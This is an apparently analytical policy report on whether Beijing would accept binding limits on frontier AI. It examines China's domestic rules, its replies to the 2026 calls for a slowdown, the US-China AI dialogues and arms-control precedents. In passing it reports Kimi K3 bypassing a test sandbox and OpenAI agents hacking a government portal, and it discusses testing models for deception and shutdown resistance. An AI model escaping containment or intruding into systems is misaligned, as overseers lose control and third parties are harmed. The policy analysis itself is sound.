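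Chen's fourth risk echoes Xi's objection to overstretching national security and, for the same reason, counts against a ceiling enforced through export controls. In the Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says each government wants to make sure the other cannot establish a "tech chokepoint" over it.

However, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wants faster progress on specific laws covering AI "research, development, application and oversight". A law that covered research could close the gap in the 2023 rules, though Chen did not say that it should restrict what companies may build.

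### A strict regulator with selective aims

Supporters of an agreement can take encouragement from China's domestic record. Its government is used to restricting its companies and usually gets its way. In 2021 it took only months to largely destroy a private tutoring industry worth many billions of dollars, and in 2023 it kept chatbots off the market until the rules were ready. Stopping large training runs would be much easier for Xi than for an American president, because no Chinese company could sue him or fund a campaign against the decision.

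The record supports this claim about capacity. Regulators would still have trouble finding a secret project, particularly a military one, but they already know the leading companies and hold great power over them. But capacity is weak evidence of intention. If a state can stop its laboratories and chooses not to, that choice is some evidence of its priorities.

A sceptic will therefore infer that Beijing restricts what threatens the Party and speeds up everything else. The 2023 rules fit this well, as does Chen's essay, in which political security comes first. Mint, relaying Bloomberg, reports that senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not advocated slowing down for safety, so the government isn't under pressure from them either.

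The sceptic's version is too narrow to explain the rules on companion chatbots and the policy on agents. Neither a chatbot that makes a lonely teenager dependent on it nor an agent that deletes a company's files directly threatens the Party. Beijing seems willing to regulate AI products for many reasons, including ordinary public safety, while leaving the training of more capable models alone. Ding's metaphor of the brakes describes this policy rather well, because rules on products can even help the push for adoption. Businesses will be slow to hand work to agents they can't trust.

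China's lack of a domestic ceiling should count little against its willingness to accept a halt, since a government willing to halt only if others do would not go first, and the United States has no such ceiling either.

The absence of less burdensome safeguards is stronger evidence. Beijing could require companies to report their largest training runs, test new models for dangerous abilities and tell the regulator when a model escapes its test environment. None of this would slow a laboratory much. The European Union already imposes similar duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it identifies using a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training. A Chinese government that was seriously worried about loss of control but afraid of falling behind could adopt most of these rules and still compete. It has so far addressed the subject mainly in guidance,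 which suggests that the worry is real but not yet urgent.

### What a rule against loss of control would require

A domestic rule to prevent loss of control would have to apply before a model is released, since a system could escape during training or testing. It would need a threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a demonstrated ability to carry out AI research unaided. Above that threshold, a developer would have to register the training run, let outside experts test whether the model deceives its evaluators or resists shutdown, and report failures. A regulator would need the power to order a pause and impose penalties large enough to deter violations. The rule would also have to cover models that a company or the army uses only internally.

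None of the measures in the table combines a capability trigger with the power to halt development, so China does not yet have such a rule, though it has some parts of one. Its registration system applies to services offered to the public, and its security assessments largely concern content. Its agent policy asks developers to be able to intervene and block, and TC260 has described the dangerous behaviour in detail.

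In August 2026 researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, Outlook India reports. A few weeks later Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, called for particular vigilance toward frontier models that get around sandboxes and attack real systems. Under guidance, Moonshot can decide for itself how to respond to the incident. A rule against loss of control would have required it to report the incident and might have required it to hold back its next model until it understood the cause.

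The mandatory standard on agents is the closest thing to a domestic test of Beijing's intentions. If it applies only to agents that companies sell, it will make Chinese AI products safer but place no new limits on the laboratories. If it also covers agents used inside the laboratories, including those that help train their successors, China will have its first binding rule on the part of AI development where its own experts think humans could lose control.

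## How Beijing answered the 2026 calls to slow AI development

Until September 2026, Chinese officials could warn about AI without having to say what they thought of slowing it down. Then the heads of three American AI companies called for a slower pace, and within two days journalists asked the foreign ministry for its view. The exchange is the closest so far to a direct test of whether Beijing would accept a limit on development, but the test is flawed because the main proposal would also have kept China behind.

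### Terms that put China last

The calls began on 12 September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He did not ask for a halt. He thought even an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

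The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out Amodei's plan. AI companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access to their work, much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments only after that. Amodei accepted that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

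In the meantime, Amodei wanted America to stay ahead because he thought a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. He also wanted measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China would therefore join last, with fewer chips, under rules that others had already written.

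Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither of them endorsed the whole plan. Donald Trump rejected it. He said on the Sunday that "whoever wins AI, wins", and the next day called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America, The Korea Times reports. So no government had offered China anything when its officials had to respond.

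### "Fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition"

In the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, a Reuters journalist mentions the three men's appeal for a slower pace and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American national security, and then asks for a comment. Guo could therefore respond to the call for a slowdown, to the claim about China, or to both.

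In a three-sentence reply, he said that AI mattered to the wellbeing of all humanity and that all parties should promote its "open and inclusive development". He added that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper efforts toward sound global governance. He did not say whether companies should slow down.

Guo also didn't say who was spreading fear, or fear of what. Dismissing warnings about AI would contradict Xi Jinping, who had raised that danger in July, but dismissing warnings about China would not. The English version from Global Times has "spreading threat narratives" instead of "fear-mongering", which better fits a complaint about the "China threat". The ministry's answer the next day also supports this reading. Anyone who quotes Guo as calling AI safety fear-mongering is probably misreading him.

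Chinese state media made it easier to misread Guo as attacking the slowdown itself. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), published that afternoon, describes the question as one about slowing AI development and leaves out the part about national security. Xinhua restored that part six hours later in a second report, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

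Only the last sentence of Guo's reply had much to do with the American calls. Most of the reply was stock language. In July, another spokesperson had opened with almost the same two sentences when asked whether China's open-source AI was a trap (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*).

### The longer answer of 15 September

Bloomberg sent the ministry a follow-up question after the next day's briefing. According to the transcript of *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*, it asked the ministry to "clarify and elaborate" on its response to the calls for a slowdown, and asked how China assessed the risks of AI, including its use to make biological weapons. The follow-up did not mention chips or a Chinese lead.

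PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that the ministry posted its answer on its website. Officials therefore had more time to choose their words than Guo had at the podium. The tone was milder. Guo had "noted" the American remarks, a diplomatic verb that expresses neither agreement nor disagreement. On weapons, he referred only to "abuse and misuse" in general.

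Much of the rest came from Xi's speech in Shanghai, including the phrases "inherent and secondary risks" and "bottom line of security". Guo said the "incredible speed" of AI development made it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He cited the new safety framework as an example.

Guo and Amodei both saw AI moving faster than the measures meant to control it, but Amodei wanted to slow the AI and Guo wanted to speed up the safeguards. This difference is the most useful evidence in the exchange, because Bloomberg had left the China threat out of its question about slowing down and the ministry had time to think about its answer. The ministry called for better safeguards and did not reject a slower pace, but it passed up an obvious opportunity to support one.

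Beijing ended its answer by saying that all countries should build a framework on "broad-based consensus", with the UN as the main channel, and that no single country or company could find effective solutions on its own (Xinhua). A plan drawn up by American companies clearly fails that standard, and a treaty drawn up by Washington and Beijing alone might too.

Although both of Guo's replies were only answers to journalists, they are the most authoritative Chinese responses to the slowdown itself.

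### The commerce ministry and the newspapers

It is less clear what the commerce ministry was responding to. Stan, relying on a *Global Times* report, writes that the ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof" that America was pursuing technological hegemony in AI. ABC News, which carried an Associated Press story, instead ties the ministry's remarks to an accusation by the FBI and two other American agencies, made in the week before the essay, that Chinese developers were carrying out "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. The ministry called this groundless, said that many companies used distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". If it said only this, it did not respond to the calls for a slowdown. Its remarks should count as weak evidence until someone produces the Chinese text.

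The newspapers were much harsher. *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to hold China back and shut it out of global governance. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the editorial added that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control". *Global Times* used this risk to argue for including China and did not suggest that anyone should slow down.

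*China Daily* called the three companies' position a "coordinated play" to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors interested. It compared their proposed coordination to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But it ended by recommending that China and America cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and it welcomed the planned talks between them (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

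Foreign readers often forget that neither newspaper speaks for the government. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by a newsletter writer called Alberto, says Xi called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The phrase came from *Global Times*, so Alberto attributed a statement from near the bottom of the Chinese hierarchy to the person at the top.

*Global Times* also quoted experts who doubted American motives. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, told the paper that no company would really slow down and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi, 2026, in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Ma is not an official, but a Chinese negotiator could easily share this suspicion.

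### Which objections would survive equal terms

Beijing was responding to a proposal under which it would slow down and stay behind. Almost any government would reject that, even one that badly wanted an equal limit. In comments to the Associated Press, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked: if America wants China's help on frontier safety while restricting its computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

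We can still learn something from the replies by asking whether each objection would apply to a limit that bound both countries equally.

| Objection | Who made it | Would it apply to an equal limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontation and vicious competition | Guo, 14 September | No |
| AI should develop openly, "for all" | Guo, 14 September | Probably, since a limit would withhold some AI from everyone |
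| No country or company can solve this alone | Guo, 15 September | Not if China helped to write it, though a two-power deal might lack wide consensus |
| Technological barriers to hold China back | *Global Times* | Only if the limit relied on export controls |
| China has no place in the club | *China Daily* | No |
| The slowdown is a response to Chinese competition | *China Daily*, Ma | Possibly, since the same suspicion could greet any American offer |

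Under an equal limit, most of the objections would disappear or become much weaker, so the harsh language of September is poor evidence that China would refuse one. The objection most likely to remain is Guo's insistence on open development for all, but he was repeating standard talking points, not responding to Amodei's terms in particular.

An equal limit could still favour America if it froze an American lead. But Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. Chinese leaders who believe that figure should worry less about being frozen in second place, and so have less reason to refuse a limit than those who doubt it.

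Anthropic was also poorly placed to call for a slowdown. In May it had published a paper about two possible futures, in one of which America keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, an article in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, Liang and Hu (2026) accused the company of urging Washington to slow down China's AI. When Anthropic then proposed that everybody slow down, Chinese readers had some reason to question whether everybody would.

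The terms may even have made Beijing less cautious. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders treat technology as a source of growth when they feel behind and tighten control when they feel strong. The control Singer and Sheehan describe is largely ideological, so the pattern may not extend to limits on frontier models. If it does, chip controls that keep China behind would make Beijing less inclined toward restraint. McGuire, as noted earlier, expects the opposite. September's replies can't show which view is right, because China was already under export controls and has not faced the same proposal without them.

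### The offer that Beijing did not make

Bad terms explain why China refused, but not why it made no counter-offer. Guo could have said that China would slow down if America did, under the same rules and inspections. Trump had just rejected any slowdown, so Washington would almost certainly have declined, and China would have looked like the responsible power while giving up almost nothing. Beijing cares a great deal about that image, yet it passed up an easy chance to improve it. I find that hard to explain if Beijing had a proposal for equal limits ready and wanted them.

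There are innocent explanations, though. A spokesperson cannot announce a major new policy in two days. Xi was also due to meet Trump on 24 September, and a serious offer would probably have waited for that meeting. And on the weekend of Amodei's essay, Xi was at the BRICS summit in New Delhi, proposing an initiative for open-source AI. Guo opened his Monday briefing with an account of it, and could hardly have called for a slowdown in the same briefing. This last explanation is still discouraging for supporters of a halt, because China's promises to developing countries will still stand the next time someone proposes one.

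Two weeks earlier, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, had published the closest thing to a symmetrical Chinese position. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes the account as a frequent signal of official thinking. The post demanded that America prove its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks. It also called for the two sides to jointly draw the line between real security threats and mere competition. Equal audits would help verify a limit on AI development, but the post came from a media account, set a condition for talks, and included no such limit among the rules it mentioned.

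Nor had China matched Amodei's offer of evaluators inside the laboratories. CNA reports that it has not proposed independent monitors of that kind.

The *Qiushi* article of November 2026 did not propose an equal ceiling either. Chinese officials may have gone further in private.

### Earlier appeals without the same terms

Two earlier appeals would have been clearer tests of Beijing's willingness to accept binding limits, because neither asked for chip controls or an American lead. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and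 broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

It isn't clear that any Chinese official answered either call. Silence would mean little, because governments rarely reply to open letters unless a journalist asks. In June 2026, after Anthropic had begun to discuss a coordinated pause, the spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should not "slide into an arena of confrontation" and was a challenge for humanity to face together. Her remark cannot count as a response to the idea of a pause, because Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) describes the question she was asked only as "related to AI".

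## What Beijing has agreed with Washington on AI

Only the American government can offer China a binding limit, although American companies can ask it to slow down. The two governments have discussed AI several times since 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed on a regular dialogue, but they have published almost nothing jointly. Each side usually issues its own readout, and the readouts often differ on what the two agreed.

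### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and called for the UN to be the main channel for governance. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden. Geneva therefore reached only dialogue, the second step of the ladder. This account of the two 2024 meetings mostly follows press reports of the time, so its exact wording should carry less weight.

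Biden and Xi went further in Lima in November 2024, agreeing that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). Both governments reportedly included the point in their summaries, which makes it the best-supported shared principle in the record.

The promise is a voluntary norm, the third step, because the leaders created no legal duty and no way to check compliance. It was also easy to make, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to take that decision. It covers only the use of one kind of weapon, so it does not limit how capable an AI system may become.

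### Beijing, May 2026

AI came up again when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, a few days after the summit, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed on talks between their governments (South China Morning Post, 2026).

The White House's account, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". When Guo used the phrase in September, he put "respect" before fairness and reciprocity. This difference is small, but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that the two governments meant different things by stability. In her account, Washington promoted the deals it had made, while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

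An agreement to hold talks belongs on the second step, and this one took four months to lead to any talks. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials from the two countries would hold their first AI dialogue of the Trump administration before Xi's visit to Washington.

### The September dialogue and the incident channel

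The most concrete item in the record began as an American proposal. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes these as incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

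China's commerce ministry counts this meeting as the first session of the AI dialogue. Its spokesperson, He Yadong, said on 24 September that the two sides had held it as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). Some foreign reports still described the November session as the first.

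Fudan University scholars expect the new talks to lean toward trade and export controls because the trade teams do most of the coordinating, whereas diplomats ran the Geneva round as an exchange on science and technology. The new talks also involve a vice-premier, who has far more authority than the officials who went to Geneva. But the foreign ministry, which wrote or published most of China's proposals on global AI governance, does not seem to be in charge. When Bloomberg asked on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and who would attend, the ministry's Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026)).

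After the summit each government published a list of results. The American list, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), appeared late on 25 September. Berkowitz reports that it announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for "SI incidents". China's foreign ministry published its list the next day. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*, the ministry announced a dialogue on the same subjects, with the next session in November, and a channel for incidents, but used the term AI for both instead of SI.

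The two lists match apart from the name. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and Beijing's list does not use the term. Taken literally, the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could mislead people into thinking that the two governments are discussing whether to build superintelligence.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs. These agreements provide only for dialogue. The channel doesn't require anyone to build or use AI differently, and it is unclear whether either side must even respond when the other uses it.

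Some Chinese negotiators seem to want more than that. Lianhe Zaobao reports that on 2 October the state-affiliated account Yuyuantantian cited them on the plans for November. They wanted the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They also wanted rules on which incidents to report, how fast and in what detail, with consequences for a side that failed to report. A duty to report, with penalties, would be the first real obligation between the two countries on AI, though it would not limit what anyone may build. The proposal comes from a media account, but it is more specific than anything in the speeches.

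Bessent's list overlaps with this one. He said that later talks might cover how to respond to autonomous agents that nobody can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). On 10 November he added that he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)), though shared testing practices would be a voluntary norm.

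United Daily News gives 27 November as the date of the next session. Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. No report of the session has appeared so far.

### Shenzhen: one meeting, two accounts

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. According to the Chinese readout, Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

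The readout presents this as Xi's view and not as something the two leaders agreed, so its claim about AI is weaker than a quick reading suggests. Beijing does record agreements when it wants to. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the same readout says the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship.

Bessent claimed much more the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report). China's readout mentions no military limits, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

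Bessent also described the agreement in three ways during one interview: it covers "any military decisions", AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and no major operation should be *launched* without a human being involved. A commander who approved an offensive and then let software choose every target would satisfy the third version but break the first. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

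If Beijing did agree to this, the norm would be voluntary and broader than the nuclear statement. The agreement would also be slightly surprising, because in A Coruña in February China had declined to endorse principles on military AI that included human responsibility for weapons. However, a remark in a private meeting is much easier to make, and to forget, than a public endorsement.

The leaders could have put it in writing. China, Russia and the United States released a joint declaration in Shenzhen on the same day, stating that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

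### The "minimum guardrails"

Some outlets reported a second result from Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents it in the headline as an agreement. The claim comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC. According to HuffPost Greece (2026), citing Reuters, Trump said he and Xi had talked about SI and thought guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions.

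Trump is the only first-hand source, and he described a shared opinion. No official text containing the phrase has surfaced from either government, nor has any Chinese confirmation.

Trump went further at the White House on 20 November, saying that "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. A plan to write guardrails later is still dialogue, whatever they turn out to be. Chinese readers learned of the remark from Global Times, which attributed it to Trump.

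### What the gaps between the accounts teach

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Highest step that both support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks on risk, concern about Chinese misuse | Talks on risk, protest at American restrictions | 2 |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Reportedly the same | 3 |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Mainly trade deals | AI talks between governments | 2 |
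| Washington, September 2026 | "SI" dialogue and incident channel | AI dialogue and incident channel | 2 |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans in military decisions, "joint guardrails" | Xi's call for coordination and human control | 2 |

The American and Chinese accounts of Shenzhen differ by a full step on the ladder. The American account implies that China had accepted a norm on military AI and was about to negotiate guardrails, while the Chinese account repeats what Xi had said in July.

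Both governments had reasons for what they said or left unsaid. KJZZ reported that Trump came home from Asia with few tangible results, and Bessent called the military agreement one of the trip's major achievements. Beijing may have had nothing to report, or may not have wanted its armed forces to learn of a new restriction from the newspapers. China's silence doesn't prove that Bessent made up the agreement, but what China accepts has to be judged mainly from what it officially endorses, and it has endorsed nothing new here.

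Trump's summaries of China's position deserve particular caution. On the morning of the September summit he wrote of AI: "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House later that day. Eight weeks later Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's public position had barely changed in that time, but Trump's description of it had shifted from leaving AI as it is to regulating it.

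Relying on Beijing's account alone can also leave out relevant facts. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that Beijing's readout of the meeting did not mention the dispute. The two countries were fighting over the same computing power that a ceiling would have to cover.

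The September dialogue and incident channel are the firmest items from 2026 because both governments announced them in similar words, but even these have little content. Both sides had announced an agreement to establish a channel, but by November The Straits Times was describing a weaker agreement "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism.

### Rules that Washington refuses

A few hours before he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told the APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" to manage. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" and would not allow it (Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Lianhe Zaobao reports that in late September he had also ruled out governing AI with Xi, because he thought it would make it harder for American companies to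 build better products than their Chinese rivals.

These refusals make it very hard to find out what China would accept. As long as Washington refuses global rules, a Chinese government that would never admit inspectors can call for such rules as freely as one that would sign a treaty with a ceiling and inspectors, because neither will have to follow any. Both would gain the same goodwill abroad, and outsiders could not tell them apart.

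On 23 October, for example, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said he wanted the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Wang is a member of the Politburo, so the statement has authority, and it goes further than anything the White House was saying at the time. But either of the two imaginary governments would willingly have had him make it.

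Xi hosted APEC, but Daily Sabah quotes him as asking only for deeper cooperation in AI and the digital economy, without details. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said there that it was "past time" for international frameworks on AI. Xi may have held back because he wanted a smooth meeting with Trump the next day. Still, a leader eager for global rules could have appealed to a sympathetic audience and contrasted his position with the American refusal.

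Trump's objection to "globalist" rules leaves room for a deal between two countries, which is presumably how he reconciles it with "joint guardrails, the two of us". When a journalist asked Guo on 28 September whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally, he repeated that the UN should be the main channel and added that China was willing to keep talking to Washington as well (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). If the United States offered a limit outside the UN that bound both countries equally, Beijing would have to decide a question its officials have avoided in speeches, which is whether going through the UN is a condition for accepting limits or an excuse for avoiding them.

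Smaller offers would be informative too, and the incident channel is the obvious place to start. If the Chinese government agreed to report AI failures promptly, with consequences for hiding them, it would be accepting some embarrassment for the sake of safety. Nobody can yet say whether it would, because neither side has published the channel's terms. It is also unclear whether China would have had to tell the United States about Kimi K3's reported escape from its British test environment, or whether the United States would have had to tell China that OpenAI's agents had hacked into an Australian government portal.

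### How far up the ladder the record reaches

The record consists of dialogue, with one or two exceptions. Both governments appear to have supported the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which meets the third step. If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is right, that is a second case.

None of the five items is legally binding, so either government could abandon them all without breaking the law. The two governments have signed no treaty on AI, and none of the readouts mentions a legal duty or a penalty. A spoken promise can occasionally bind a state under international law, but only if the state meant it to, and nothing suggests that either president did.

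The record also contains nothing about limiting AI development. The two governments have talked about who decides to fire a weapon, whom to call after an accident and how to test a model before release. None of this would stop a laboratory from training a more powerful system, and Washington has shown no more interest in such a limit than Beijing has. Bessent said in the same CNBC interview that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

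Washington alone imposes the binding rules that slow Chinese AI development. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027. A new American rule, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, is meant to cut off that access.

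The two men plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text there that repeated Bessent's words on military decisions would show that China publicly accepts the norm. If Beijing again publishes only its call for human control, Bessent's account will be harder to believe.

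## Whether Chinese statements came before binding commitments in arms control and climate

Nobody has seen how China would respond to an American offer of binding limits on AI, but its record on other subjects goes back sixty years. China has denounced treaties that it later joined, and it has called for at least one ban that it has done little to bring about. Five cases give some idea of how well its statements predicted which limits it would accept, which is a separate question from whether it then complied with them.

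### Nuclear weapons and nuclear tests

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred all other members from acquiring them. China was one of the five because it had tested a bomb in October 1964, but it called the treaty discriminatory and refused to sign, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. *People's Daily* described the treaty as "a big nuclear collusion" between the superpowers. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002) recounts that the Chinese government had argued in 1963 that world peace would be safer if more socialist countries had the bomb. Chinese leaders were still calling the treaty a conspiracy in 1978.

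China's commitments then went further than its official statements. In 1984 it joined the International Atomic Energy Agency and promised to put its nuclear exports under international safeguards. A few years later, Chinese arms control officials noticed that their government was opposing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty even though it had already accepted most of the treaty's obligations, so joining would require almost nothing new. China sent observers to the treaty's review conference in August 1990, and a year later Premier Li Peng announced that China had decided "in principle" to sign (Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*). It joined in March 1992, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *In the Nuclear Field*.

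The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids China to help other countries get nuclear weapons, but it sets no ceiling on the size of China's own arsenal. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is more restrictive because it prohibits all nuclear explosions, including China's own.

By 1992 Russia, France and the United States had all stopped nuclear testing, at least temporarily, but China had not. It continued to test once or twice a year while governments negotiated the test ban in Geneva from 1994 to 1996 (Johnson 2013, *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*). The Chinese government had said in October 1993 that it wanted a treaty by 1996 and would stop testing once the treaty was in force. It also wanted an exemption for "peaceful" explosions. In June 1996 The Independent reported that China had dropped its demand for the exemption and would stop testing when the treaty was signed,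 without waiting for ratification.

China held its last nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium from the next day. In the accompanying statement, China (1996) declared that it had built "a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force". It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September, the day the treaty opened for signature.

Supporters of an AI halt could find considerable support in this case. As China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* describes, China agreed to give up nuclear testing completely, under a treaty with a global network of monitoring stations and a right to on-site inspections. It agreed even though it was far behind the United States, having conducted 45 tests to America's more than 1,000. So Beijing has been willing to sign a limit that would preserve a rival's lead.

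China has signed the nuclear test-ban treaty, which provides for on-site inspections, but neither China nor the United States has ratified it (The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*). The treaty can't enter into force until 44 named countries, including both of them, ratify it. Until then, nobody can demand an on-site inspection in China.

### Greenhouse gases and refrigerants

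At the Copenhagen climate talks in December 2009, China refused a binding cap on its emissions and resisted foreign checks on its domestic measures. Shortly before the talks, it had offered to cut its carbon emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020, a target that let total emissions keep growing. Chinese negotiators argued that rich countries had caused most of the problem and that poorer ones had a right to develop, and Chinese officials now make a similar argument about AI.

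Six years later China joined in adopting the Paris Agreement, and it ratified the agreement on 3 September 2016, alongside the United States. The agreement contains no cap of the kind China had refused, so this was less of a reversal than it may appear. Each government must submit a national target, report on its progress and submit a new target every five years, but it chooses the target itself and has no legal duty to meet it.

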